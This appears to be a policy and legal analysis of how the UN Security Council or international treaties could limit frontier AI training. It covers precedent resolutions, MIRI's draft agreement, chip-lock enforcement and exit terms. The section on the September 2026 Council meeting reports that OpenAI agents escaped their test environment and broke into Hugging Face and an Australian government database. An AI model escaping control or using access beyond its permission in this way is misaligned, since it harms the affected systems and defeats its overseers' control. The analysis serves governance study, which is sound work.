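| Resolution | The threat | What the Council wanted from states | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1373 (2001) | Any act of international terrorism | Binding: criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven | Reports to a committee |
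| 1540 (2004) | The spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Binding: outlaw these weapons for non-state actors, control materials and exports | Reports to a committee |
| 2177 (2014) | The Ebola outbreak in West Africa | Not clearly binding: lift travel restrictions, send help | No committee |

The Council adopted Resolution 1373 seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many of the resolution's duties came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified and that was not yet in force. Every UN member then had to obey rules that most had not accepted. The Council could in principle do the same with an AI treaty that few governments had joined.

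The Ebola resolution shows that the Security Council can find a threat to international peace even when nobody has attacked anyone. In the preamble, which Blätter's *Dokumente zum Zeitgeschehen* reprints, the Council said that the outbreak was undermining the stability of the worst-affected countries and could lead to unrest and a worse political climate, and concluded that its "unprecedented extent" was a threat to international peace. The Global Observatory suggested at the time that the Council might be continuing to push the boundaries of Article 39. But the finding had modest consequences. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that the Council "calls on" states to lift their travel restrictions, and the Council imposed no sanctions on those that kept them.

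A finding on AI could use either kind of reasoning. If advanced models help people make biological weapons, the danger is close to the one in Resolution 1540. If AI agents escape their developers' control and attack computers abroad, the danger crosses borders much as a disease does. The Council could act before a disaster, as it did in 2004 against nuclear terrorism that had not happened. It would still have to show that the measure addresses the danger, because a government could accept that runaway AI threatens the peace but deny that a particular FLOP limit addresses that threat.

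Governments do not always want the Council to find a threat to the peace, even where the facts would support it. In July 2020 the Council called the COVID-19 pandemic only "likely to endanger" international peace, a weaker phrase than it had used for Ebola. In December 2021 twelve members voted for a draft resolution that would have made climate change a regular part of the Council's work on conflict, but Russia vetoed it.

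### Resolution 1540 as a model

Resolution 1540 would be the easiest of the three to adapt. According to Chatham House, the British research institute, the Council's 1992 declaration that the spread of these weapons was a threat to peace allowed it to set binding rules under Chapter VII. *S/RES/1540 (2004)* forbids states to support non-state actors that try to obtain such weapons. It also requires every state to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against non-state actors acquiring or using them. Under paragraph 3, states must account for sensitive materials, guard them, and police their borders and exports.

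The Council asked each state for a report within six months and set up a committee of its fifteen members to receive the reports. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* records that the Council extended the committee's two-year mandate in 2006. The committee's current mandate runs until 2032. More than 180 states have reported at least once. The committee can ask questions and arrange technical help, but it cannot inspect a laboratory or penalise a state for weak laws.

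The resolution authorises no coercion. In paragraph 11 the Council said it intended to monitor implementation and to take "further decisions which may be required". This resembles the promise of "further steps" in the Iraq ceasefire resolution, but "decisions" more clearly leaves any further action to the Council, and there was no earlier authorisation of force to revive. The sponsors had dropped a reference to interdicting shipments because China objected. Britain's ambassador told the Council before the vote that the text did not authorise enforcement action against states, or against non-state actors on another state's territory, and that any such action would need a new decision.

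Resolution 1373 was worded less carefully. In it, the Council decided that all states shall "take the necessary steps to prevent the commission of terrorist acts". Byers pointed out in 2002 that a government could try to read this as almost unlimited permission to use force. A resolution that told states to take the necessary steps to prevent illegal AI training would be open to the same reading.

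An AI resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could require every state to prohibit companies from training above a fixed number of FLOP without a licence. Each government would then write its own law and could decide whether two linked jobs count as one run. A committee that only read reports might notice that two countries had decided this differently, but it could not tell what had run in a data centre.

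The 1540 model has a larger gap. The Council defined a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". It wanted to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists and smugglers, and it did not restrict the five permanent members' own arsenals. If an AI resolution used the same definition, a company training a model with its government's approval would fall outside the ban. Closing this gap would mean restricting what governments themselves do or permit, and Resolution 1540 is a much weaker precedent for that.

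### Objections to the Council as a legislator

Resolutions 1373 and 1540 look more like legislation than crisis management, because they impose general duties on all states indefinitely. The jurist Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that the Charter empowers the Council only to respond to specific situations, and that the Council exceeded this power by adopting Resolution 1373. Stefan Talmon took the opposite view in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005). Article 39 does not confine a threat to the peace to one place or dispute, and the list of measures in Article 41 is only illustrative.

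Many governments worried more about who was making the rules. When the Security Council debated the draft of Resolution 1540 in April 2004, India complained that the Council was assuming ever wider powers to legislate for all states. Pakistan objected that fifteen countries, five of them with vetoes, did not represent the rest. Any of those five can also veto a penalty against itself. Because a resolution of this kind has no end date, it stays in force until the Council repeals it, and any of the five can veto the repeal.

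Supporters answered that a treaty would take years to negotiate and that the most dangerous states might never join. They presented the resolution as filling a gap, and the Council stated in the text that the resolution did not alter the rights and duties of parties to the existing weapons treaties. Pakistan, then a Council member, eventually voted for it. The reports that nearly all states have since filed suggest that these states accept the Council's power to make such rules, or at least no longer think it worth contesting.

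Part of this defence would not carry over to AI. Most states had already renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty, so Resolution 1540 mainly extended a shared prohibition to private groups. No treaty in force prohibits large training runs, and most uses of large models are lawful and valuable. Talmon held that Council legislation must be proportionate to the threat, which would be harder to show for a training limit than for a ban on private nuclear weapons. But the argument from urgency seems stronger for AI, because developers can train several generations of models in the time it takes to negotiate and ratify a treaty.

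The Council probably has the legal power to restrict frontier training. It has wide discretion over what counts as a threat, and states have complied with its general rules before. A narrow limit with a stated reason for the threshold and a review date would be easier to defend than an open-ended ban.

### From the first AI debate to September 2026

The Council's members have discussed AI but have not adopted rules for it. Britain held the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States held the next in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea's president chaired another in September 2025. At that meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

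On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece promised in a joint statement to "remain seized" of what AI means for the Council's work, but took no position on governing AI. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, attributes this careful wording to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

France convened a ministerial meeting of the Security Council on 23 September 2026, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the first Council meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. In July, agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day of the meeting,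 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government health statistics database.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that the agents had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human". According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system, and international agreements to promote safe-by-design AI. Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reports that Bengio also called for frontier AI to be licensed. Licensing is the proposal closest to a legal limit on training. The companies had said they would slow down if competition allowed it, and Bengio said they already can.

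Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for less. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he suggested narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, evaluations that keep up with the technology, and common standards for testing models. He also wanted verification systems and international reporting of serious incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can control them. He asked governments for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities.

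A ban on AI-made biological weapons would fit easily under Resolution 1540, which already forbids the private manufacture of such weapons by any means. The standards and reporting systems would help inspectors if there were a cap on training, but neither executive's list, as the press reported it, included one.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, considered the concentration of powerful AI in a few companies and countries a bigger risk than powerful AI itself, and defended openly available models. His company had used a Chinese model against OpenAI's agents because it was less restricted than comparable American ones, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A compute limit that allowed only a few licensed runs could worsen the concentration he described.

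### What the governments said

France argued for the Council's jurisdiction on the grounds that AI makes dual-use cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which is close to the reasoning behind Resolution 1540. According to Xinhua (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*), Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot urged states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen supervision and create a global governance mechanism.

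The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed that governments could not leave safety to companies. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives his priorities as rigorous testing, visibility into what the companies are doing, and stronger defences against misuse. He wanted a "single set of global principles and standards" and pointed to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but he did not ask the Council to adopt anything.

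The United States rejected international control of AI. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that the pace of AI's progress was "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with new global structures. He said dialogue at the UN could not be allowed to "drift towards global governance", and he wanted countries to share best practices and build their own expertise. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

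China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for giving development and security equal importance. He said technology giants should submit to regulation by law. But he devoted much of his speech to attacking "certain major Powers" for trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly. China therefore supports international governance in general, but it would have reason to oppose a limit that preserved the American lead. Russia's deputy ambassador said that states should decide on controls at the national level and that any dialogue must proceed by consensus.

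### The talks between Trump and Xi

President Xi Jinping met Trump in Washington the day after the Council's meeting. The two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Neither side accepted a limit on training. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports.

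The channel resembles a mandate that has only its monitoring layer. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. This arrangement is reasonable for a warning line, since governments may share bad news more readily if it cannot be used as evidence against them. But the channel would not help to decide whether somebody had broken a limit.

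The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, so a country could honour it while training models of any size.

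Trump said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but in Shenzhen he again opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He may want national rules, or a bargain with China alone. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. The United States is thus already trying to limit training in China by refusing to sell or rent out computing power. It can do this without a Security Council vote, and it has not accepted any limit on its own training in exchange.

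### Whose consent a limit would need

Even with all five permanent members in favour, a limit would need the votes of at least four of the ten elected members, but the permanent members' consent would be harder to get. The United States and China dominate AI development. Britain and France have smaller AI industries and have so far been the most willing of the five to discuss common rules. Russia has no leading frontier developer to protect, but it objects to international control in principle and could veto a limit.

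The overlap between veto holders and leading AI developers is partly an accident of history. The permanent seats went to the main victors of the Second World War, while the most capable models come from countries that can pay for huge numbers of chips and the electricity to run them. The two largest economies, the United States and China, have both permanent seats and the money for frontier training. In the three precedents, the permanent members gave up little. Resolution 1540 did not require them to give up any warheads, whereas a limit on frontier training would affect American and Chinese companies first.

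A permanent member could also abstain, as China and Russia did over Gaza. Abstaining required little of them because the duties fell mainly on others. But if the United States abstained and a training limit passed, it would have to enforce that limit on its own developers.

In its September 2026 study of the Council, the NYU Center on International Cooperation similarly concludes that the permanent members lack the agreement needed to create a dedicated AI body or even a new agenda item. The Center expects the Council to adapt what it has, through regular briefings, closer attention to AI in its work on particular countries, and expert panels that look for violations involving technology. It also recommends clarifying how AI relates to Article 39. These steps would do little to restrict frontier training, because the Council's sanctions panels cover only countries or groups already under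 sanctions. A panel on North Korea could trace smuggled chips, but no panel examines data centres in the United States or China.

The study argues that AI fits the Council's role poorly largely because responsibility is hard to attribute. The Council's founders had in mind identifiable actors whose conduct others could recognise as a threat, while AI involves private companies and systems that outsiders cannot easily observe. This is a serious obstacle to deciding that a particular state has broken a limit. It matters less for finding a threat under Article 39, since the Council declared Ebola a threat without blaming anyone. The Council seems to lack the political will to make such a finding about AI.

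The study also suggests that repeated debates could help form customary international law, the unwritten rules that come from what states do and accept as law. Debates could do this for an idea such as meaningful human control over weapons, which many governments already endorse. They are much less likely to produce a limit on training while the leading developer's government tells the Council that it rejects one.

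An agreement between the United States and China would do more to make Council restrictions possible than further Council debates. The Council endorsed the Iran nuclear deal and the American and Russian plan for Syria's chemical weapons only after the powers concerned had settled the terms, and it could extend an American and Chinese limit to all other countries in the same way. The objections India and Pakistan raised in 2004 would then return more strongly, because two countries would have written a rule for the whole world after building their own most powerful models.

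## Where draft AI agreements place judgment and enforcement

The most detailed draft of a limit led by the United States and China is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. The draft has fifteen articles, almost all of them annotated. Any country could join, but at first only the United States and China would sit on the council that judges violations. An official finding against either would be very hard to obtain, but any member could attack a suspected violator without one.

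Scher and colleagues call the draft an example, describe its numbers as guesses, and acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to adopt it. The draft is still useful because it answers questions about judgment and force that negotiators often leave open.

### The limits and who checks them

Article I bans the development of artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict whether a future model will meet that definition, so Article IV limits training compute instead.

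The draft agreement bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and, for models that existed before the agreement, further training above 10²³ FLOP. Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs approval. Owners must keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and supervised facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's estimate, a hidden cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

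This is a strict limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows where the danger begins and because algorithms keep improving. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and chips. Other proposals differ widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

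A new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would track chips from the factory to the data centre and monitor their use. Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, the government responsible would report the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing.

This would settle many disputes before training began. Suppose a Chinese company plans two jobs of 8 × 10²³ FLOP each. Both exceed 10²², so the inspectors would read the code for both, and the American inspector could refuse if the jobs looked like one run of 1.6 × 10²⁴. The draft defines a training run as any "computational process" that optimises a model's parameters. This leaves unclear whether two jobs that exchange data are one process or two, so the inspectors would have to decide. A company that expected them to refuse would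 have a reason to hide the jobs, and if it did, someone would have to establish a violation afterwards.

### What happens when Washington and Beijing disagree

The draft gives its Executive Council two initial members, the United States and China. The Council needs consensus for all "proactive" decisions. The draft does not define "proactive", but a finding that leads to sanctions seems to qualify. Each member can also veto any decision of the technical body. The effect of a disagreement between members depends on the question they are deciding.

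| Question | Result if the two disagree |
|---|---|
| May a run above 10²² FLOP start? | It does not start |
| Should inspectors visit a suspected site? | They do not go |
| Did a party violate the agreement? | The council makes no finding |
| Should an emergency change to a limit continue? | It lapses after 30 days |
| Was an attack on a data centre justified? | The council makes no finding |

For openly declared training, the stricter government therefore prevails. For suspected cheating, the accused government prevails if it is one of the two.

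Article XI sets out the procedure for accusations. A government that suspects another of cheating notifies it, and the accused government must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. (The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which this article is based, allows 10 days.) An accuser that is not satisfied with the explanation can take the matter to the Executive Council, which has no deadline of its own. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

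If the Chinese company had hidden its two jobs, the United States could demand an explanation and receive a denial within the week. It could then ask for a short-notice "challenge inspection", which China could refuse. Scher and colleagues also took this kind of inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets an inspection go ahead unless its council stops it. Their draft instead requires both members to vote for an inspection and the inspected government to approve the inspectors.

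The United States could instead ask the council for a finding based on its own intelligence, but China could block that too. The draft does not require an accused member to abstain. Such a rule would not help much, because it would leave the accuser as the only judge in a council of two.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator", which it could be in a dispute between, say, France and Japan. The draft's notes also compare it to the IAEA's board, which oversees nuclear safeguards, but that board decides by majority and found Iran in non-compliance over Chinese and Russian objections.

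Every other party is in a much weaker position. France, for example, would have no vote on whether inspectors visited it, up to 20 times a year, or on whether it had to surrender its chips, though the council could invite it to join the discussion. The objections India and Pakistan made to rule by the Security Council would apply even more strongly to a council of two.

There is a reasonable case for the two-member council. No limit would work without the United States and China, and neither is likely to join a body that could outvote it on its own security. Scher and colleagues also expect each to rely mainly on its own intelligence services, and they require the technical body to pass everything it learns to both. The United States could therefore be fairly sure that China was cheating even if the council never said so. The draft cites the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow,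 which similarly left verification to the parties. But when the United States concluded that Russia was violating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it withdrew, and the treaty collapsed. MIRI's draft gives an accuser an option other than withdrawal.

### Protective Actions

Under Article XII, any party may take what the draft calls *Protective Actions* without asking the council first. The party needs "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware, and they can target a country that never joined the agreement.

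A definition in Article II broadens this power. Unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so an attacker would not have to show that anyone was trying to build one. The attacker would still have to act proportionately and only where necessary. Credible evidence that the two Chinese jobs were one run would satisfy the first condition for a strike.

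Scher and colleagues explain why they state a power that other treaties leave unstated. They think the agreement depends on deterrence, because some governments may wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them. They expect deterrence to work better if everyone knows the possible consequences. They also argue that no treaty can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires. If attacks are possible anyway, a treaty that mentions them can at least set limits on them.

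They included several:

- Force is a last resort. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council come first.
- The attacker must minimise harm to civilians where practical, and may not seek territory, resources or a change of government.
- It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
- The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards. If it finds that one was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond as it would to any other violation.

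In return, the other parties promise not to treat a "measured" action as a provocation or to retaliate for it.

The legal basis for Protective Actions is doubtful. Article XII "authorizes" them and cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. MIRI's summary uses the same verb, but MIRI also describes the agreement as one that "acknowledges the right" of states to carry out such operations. The difference matters because a treaty cannot create a right to use force that the Charter denies. Whether self-defence covers an attack on a training run is also disputable.

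The precedents in the draft also give little legal support for an attack. One is Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which leaves the decision to the Security Council rather than the attacker. The others include the reported American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 air strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. These show that governments attack weapons programmes they fear, but not that other governments accept such attacks as lawful.

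### Testing the safeguards

Suppose the United States bombs the Chinese data centre and argues that this was a last resort because the training run might have finished within weeks. The exception for time-sensitive situations seems to cover that, and it could cover most cases, since the draft justifies early action by the speed of the threat. Article XI sets short deadlines so that governments will wait for a ruling before they attack. But the United States has little reason to wait, because it knows that China can block any ruling against itself.

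The council then reviews the strike. Any finding needs consensus, so the United States can block a finding that the strike was unjustified, and China can block a finding that it was proper. The United States insists that the strike was measured and that China has promised not to retaliate. China answers that the strike was not measured, so the promise does not apply. Both readings are arguable, and nobody has the authority to choose between them.

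The draft leaves no doubt that a single state may act, which makes it much clearer on that point than Resolution 1441 on Iraq. It leaves unclear whether a particular attack met the conditions, and a government would need to know this before deciding whether to retaliate.

The rules on ending an operation have a similar weakness. An attacker must stop when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity is over, when someone has verified that the chips are gone, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. The draft does not specify who issues the certificate. If the technical body issues it, either council member can veto it, and if the council issues it, both members must agree. An attacker with a seat on the council could therefore use a *reverse veto* to block the certificate that would oblige it to stop.

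Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would be a particularly difficult case. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections without signing, as it does for its nuclear facilities. If China claimed credible evidence that a Taiwanese factory was supplying a secret project, China could invoke Article XII to seize or disable equipment there. The ban on using Protective Actions as a pretext for taking territory was written for this kind of situation, but the council could not find China in violation without China's agreement.

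The safeguards would work better against smaller countries. If India attacked a data centre in Pakistan and both council members disapproved, they could condemn the attack and call for sanctions. The duty to publish reasons and targets would also make it easier to check any attacker's later excuses. An honest government might well observe the limits without enforcement, but the draft is meant for what its authors call a low-trust environment, where a review that either great power can stop offers little protection.

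The consensus rule also makes unilateral action under Article XII more likely. If an accused council member blocks an inspection and then a finding, the accuser is left with its own sanctions and, if they fail, force, because neither needs anyone else's agreement.

### Other ways to divide the powers

An earlier MIRI draft proposes a larger council. It appeared in 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under *Article III*, the council's fifteen members are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Each has one vote and none has a veto. A simple majority can approve an inspection. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes are enough if only ten members attend.

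Such a council could inspect an American or Chinese data centre against its owner's wishes and find that the American or Chinese government had broken the rules. Under *Article XII* on the same website, it would also report its review of every Protective Action to a conference of all parties, where an attacker would have to answer to the other governments. The power to attack is otherwise almost identical to that in the later draft, but it is harder to justify here because the council could actually reach a decision. The drawback is that the United States and China might refuse to join, and without them the treaty could not stop most frontier training.

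The "conditional AI safety treaty" that Scholefield and colleagues propose is much less confrontational. Developers training models above a compute threshold would have to let AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test those models during training. The institutes would set and revise the threshold. If they decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty would have to make sure its development paused.

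This makes the central judgment a technical one about a model rather than a legal one about a government. A model trained openly and with every required audit could still be too dangerous to keep training, in which case a pause would not imply that anyone had cheated. That should make the pause easier for a government to accept. But the science of testing models is immature, and two competent institutes could disagree about the same results. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests cannot certify a model as safe.

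Scholefield and colleagues also leave open which institutes would have to agree. Research they cite suggests that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so others would have to accept its results. American and Chinese institutes, for example, would then each judge their own country's models. If one approved a model that the other considered dangerous, the proposal names nobody to settle the disagreement. In their abstract, Scholefield and colleagues give the institutes "authority to pause development", but in their recommendations "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement lies with states. They suggest that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between governments, but do not give it power over a state that refuses to pause.

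In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a design that relies on trade. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, an International AI Organisation would certify countries that met international standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones to keep their certificates. Refusing certification would largely serve as a finding that a country had not met the standards, and the trade restrictions would follow from the rules without a vote on each case. The pressure would depend on who took part. A country shut out of the American and Chinese markets would lose a lot, but the organisation would struggle to withhold a certificate from the United States or China.

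| Proposal | Who finds the facts | Who declares a breach | Who chooses the response | May one state act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body, plus American and Chinese intelligence | Two-member council, by consensus | The council, or any party under Article XII | Yes, even by force |
| Earlier MIRI draft | Technical secretariat | Fifteen-member council, by majority | The council, or any party under Article XII | Yes, even by force |
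| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes, perhaps with international inspectors | Institutes judge the model, but nobody is named to judge a state | The treaty prescribes a pause, which states carry out | Not addressed |
| Trager and colleagues | International AI Organisation | The same organisation, by refusing a certificate | The rules prescribe trade restrictions | Certified states must restrict trade |

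Where a proposal does not address action by a single state, the general law on countermeasures and force still applies.

### Leaving the agreement

A government that leaves a treaty can no longer violate it, so the exit terms partly determine what enforcement can achieve. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the exit clauses of several arms control and environmental treaties. None of the clauses specified what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. Most dealt with a state that wanted to leave early.

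Finke recommends a five-year AI agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could withdraw earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far had taken about that long, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead if a country outside the agreement started to build one.

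MIRI's draft is far stricter. It has no end date, and withdrawal takes 12 months. A country must hand over or disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every chip cluster above the 16-H100 limit before it leaves. It can still face Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues had in mind North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. They do not explain whether the United States or China would keep its council seat during its year of notice, which would let it veto the arrangements for taking away its own chips.

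Finke's terms favour governments that want the limit to end, because they can wait five years and refuse an extension, while MIRI's let a government that wants to keep the limit veto any relaxation forever. Finke's version seems more likely to attract signatures, and he warns that violations are more likely if a treaty leaves governments too little freedom. But he concedes that with a fixed end date, developers could spend the last years preparing to race. A four-month exit would do little to hold back a government that had already decided to build a dangerous model.

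### Keys to each other's chips

Finke distinguishes two ways parties might enforce a limit. In the first, as with most treaties, a violation could lead to sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council. He expects this to put little material pressure on great powers, whose main reason to comply would be their reputation. In the second, the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any one of them can halt another's development by withholding its key. He considers this more favourable, but his analysis assumes that no such system exists.

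The notes to MIRI's draft describe two versions of the idea. The United States and China could install killswitches in each other's data centres that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. Alternatively, manufacturers could build chips with a lock that needs regular approval from several governments. If each approval lasted 30 days, a chip would check every 30 days for valid digital signatures from all those governments and stop running if any were missing.

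Chips with a killswitch run until someone shuts them off, while chips with a lock run only if the required keyholders sign. If five governments hold keys and a chip needs all five signatures, any one of them can stop it by refusing to sign. If the chip needs only three signatures, three governments must refuse. In general, a chip that needs *k* of *n* signatures stops when *n* − *k* + 1 keyholders withhold theirs.

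Scher and colleagues mention both devices as options but leave them out of the articles. Article VII does include the possibility of remote controls that would let the Executive Council disable chips whose use it could not verify. Since the council acts by consensus, the United States and China would each have to agree to let it shut down their own chips.

A key that one government can use alone is in substance unilateral enforcement, agreed in advance. One state would decide that another had cheated and would stop the other's computers, without a central body deciding the facts. The target's earlier consent changes the legal position, because a government that accepted the lock by treaty could hardly call its use a violation of its territory. But consent does not make the accusation more reliable. The sanctions snapback on Iran had the same weakness, because a single participant's complaint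 could start it.

A lock would nevertheless be a much better form of unilateral enforcement than a Protective Action. Nobody has to die, and a mistaken shutdown can end as soon as the keyholder signs again, which isn't possible with a permanent killswitch. The harm could still be large, since the same chips might run hospital software or banking systems as well as training jobs. A government could also threaten to withhold its signature to win a trade dispute. The other country could withhold its own signature in response, which would discourage abuse but could leave both countries without most of their AI services.

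The treaty could reduce these risks by letting a government withhold its signature only after a board had found a violation. The shutdown would then be the response step of a *layered mandate* instead of a unilateral act. But if the hardware still let one government stop the chips before the board had voted, the rule would work only if that government chose to wait. A lock that needed three signatures out of five would itself enforce the requirement for wider agreement. The board would still have to judge whether there had been a violation, because technology cannot do that. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes between an agreement's rules, the institution that enforces them and the technical mechanisms that institution uses, and a lock is only a technical mechanism.

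The hardware to enforce limits is not ready either. Scher and Thiergart described a secure processor that could be attached to an AI chip, control which other chips it communicates with, and destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed hardware-enabled enforcement among the mechanisms that do not yet exist at the standard a treaty would need. Even if the processor worked perfectly, it would restrict only the chips fitted with it. A country outside the agreement could train on older chips or chips it made itself, and the parties would again have to decide whether any one of them could use force to stop it.

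## What a mandate can do to rule out unilateral enforcement

MIRI's draft would let any party attack a data centre on its own judgment. Suppose the drafters of a limit on frontier training wanted the opposite, a mandate that leaves no state free to enforce the limit alone by force. They could claim to have written one if four things were true:

1. The text of the mandate authorises no force.
2. The mandate reserves the determination of a breach, and the choice of response, to its central body.
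3. No earlier resolution or treaty contains an authorisation that a state could fall back on.
4. No right outside the mandate permits force over a breach.

If a mandate ruled out unilateral enforcement, a state that bombed a data centre for exceeding the training limit would break international law, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the attack and no exception would cover it. Good drafting can secure most of this, but it cannot remove rights that exist outside the mandate. The right of self-defence is older than the Charter, and no resolution can abolish it.

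### What the text can settle

A Security Council resolution that does not mention force does not permit it. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) sets out the law as a group of military and academic lawyers understood it. According to the manual, a finding that something threatens the peace never authorises force by implication, and the Council must authorise it explicitly. The Council's members know how to do this, having done so about 170 times since 1990, counting renewals.

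Drafters could add a disclaimer that "nothing in this resolution authorises the use of force". The disclaimer in Resolution 1929 on Iran (2010) was weaker. In it, the Council stressed only that nothing in the text "compels" states to use force, so a government could still argue that the resolution permitted it.

The mandate must also give the central body the exclusive power to judge breaches, so that no state may treat its own conclusion as a determination. If the mandate provides only that the Council "will assess" reported breaches, a government can claim that it may assess them too, as American lawyers did over Iraq.

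The UN's plan to replace self-help with collective security failed, but that failure does not return the Security Council's powers to individual states. Franck (2001), a law professor at New York University, explains that the UN's founders wrongly assumed that the Council would decide quickly and objectively when to act, and that states would give it the forces to do so. Some governments would argue that a body which cannot act has lost its monopoly on enforcement, but Graham's manual treats the Council's power to bind states as exclusive even when a veto stops it from acting.

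No earlier authorisation of force over AI exists to be revived, but a similar problem could arise if a ceasefire included a limit on training. Graham's experts could not agree whether a material breach of a permanent ceasefire lets the other side resume fighting on its own judgment, or whether the Council must first find that a breach has occurred. A peace settlement that limits compute would therefore need a clause saying which rule applies.

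### Self-defence and the dispute over imminence

Under Article 51, nothing in the UN Charter impairs the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Security Council gets its powers from the Charter, so it cannot write a mandate that removes this right, and a treaty on AI would rank below the Charter.

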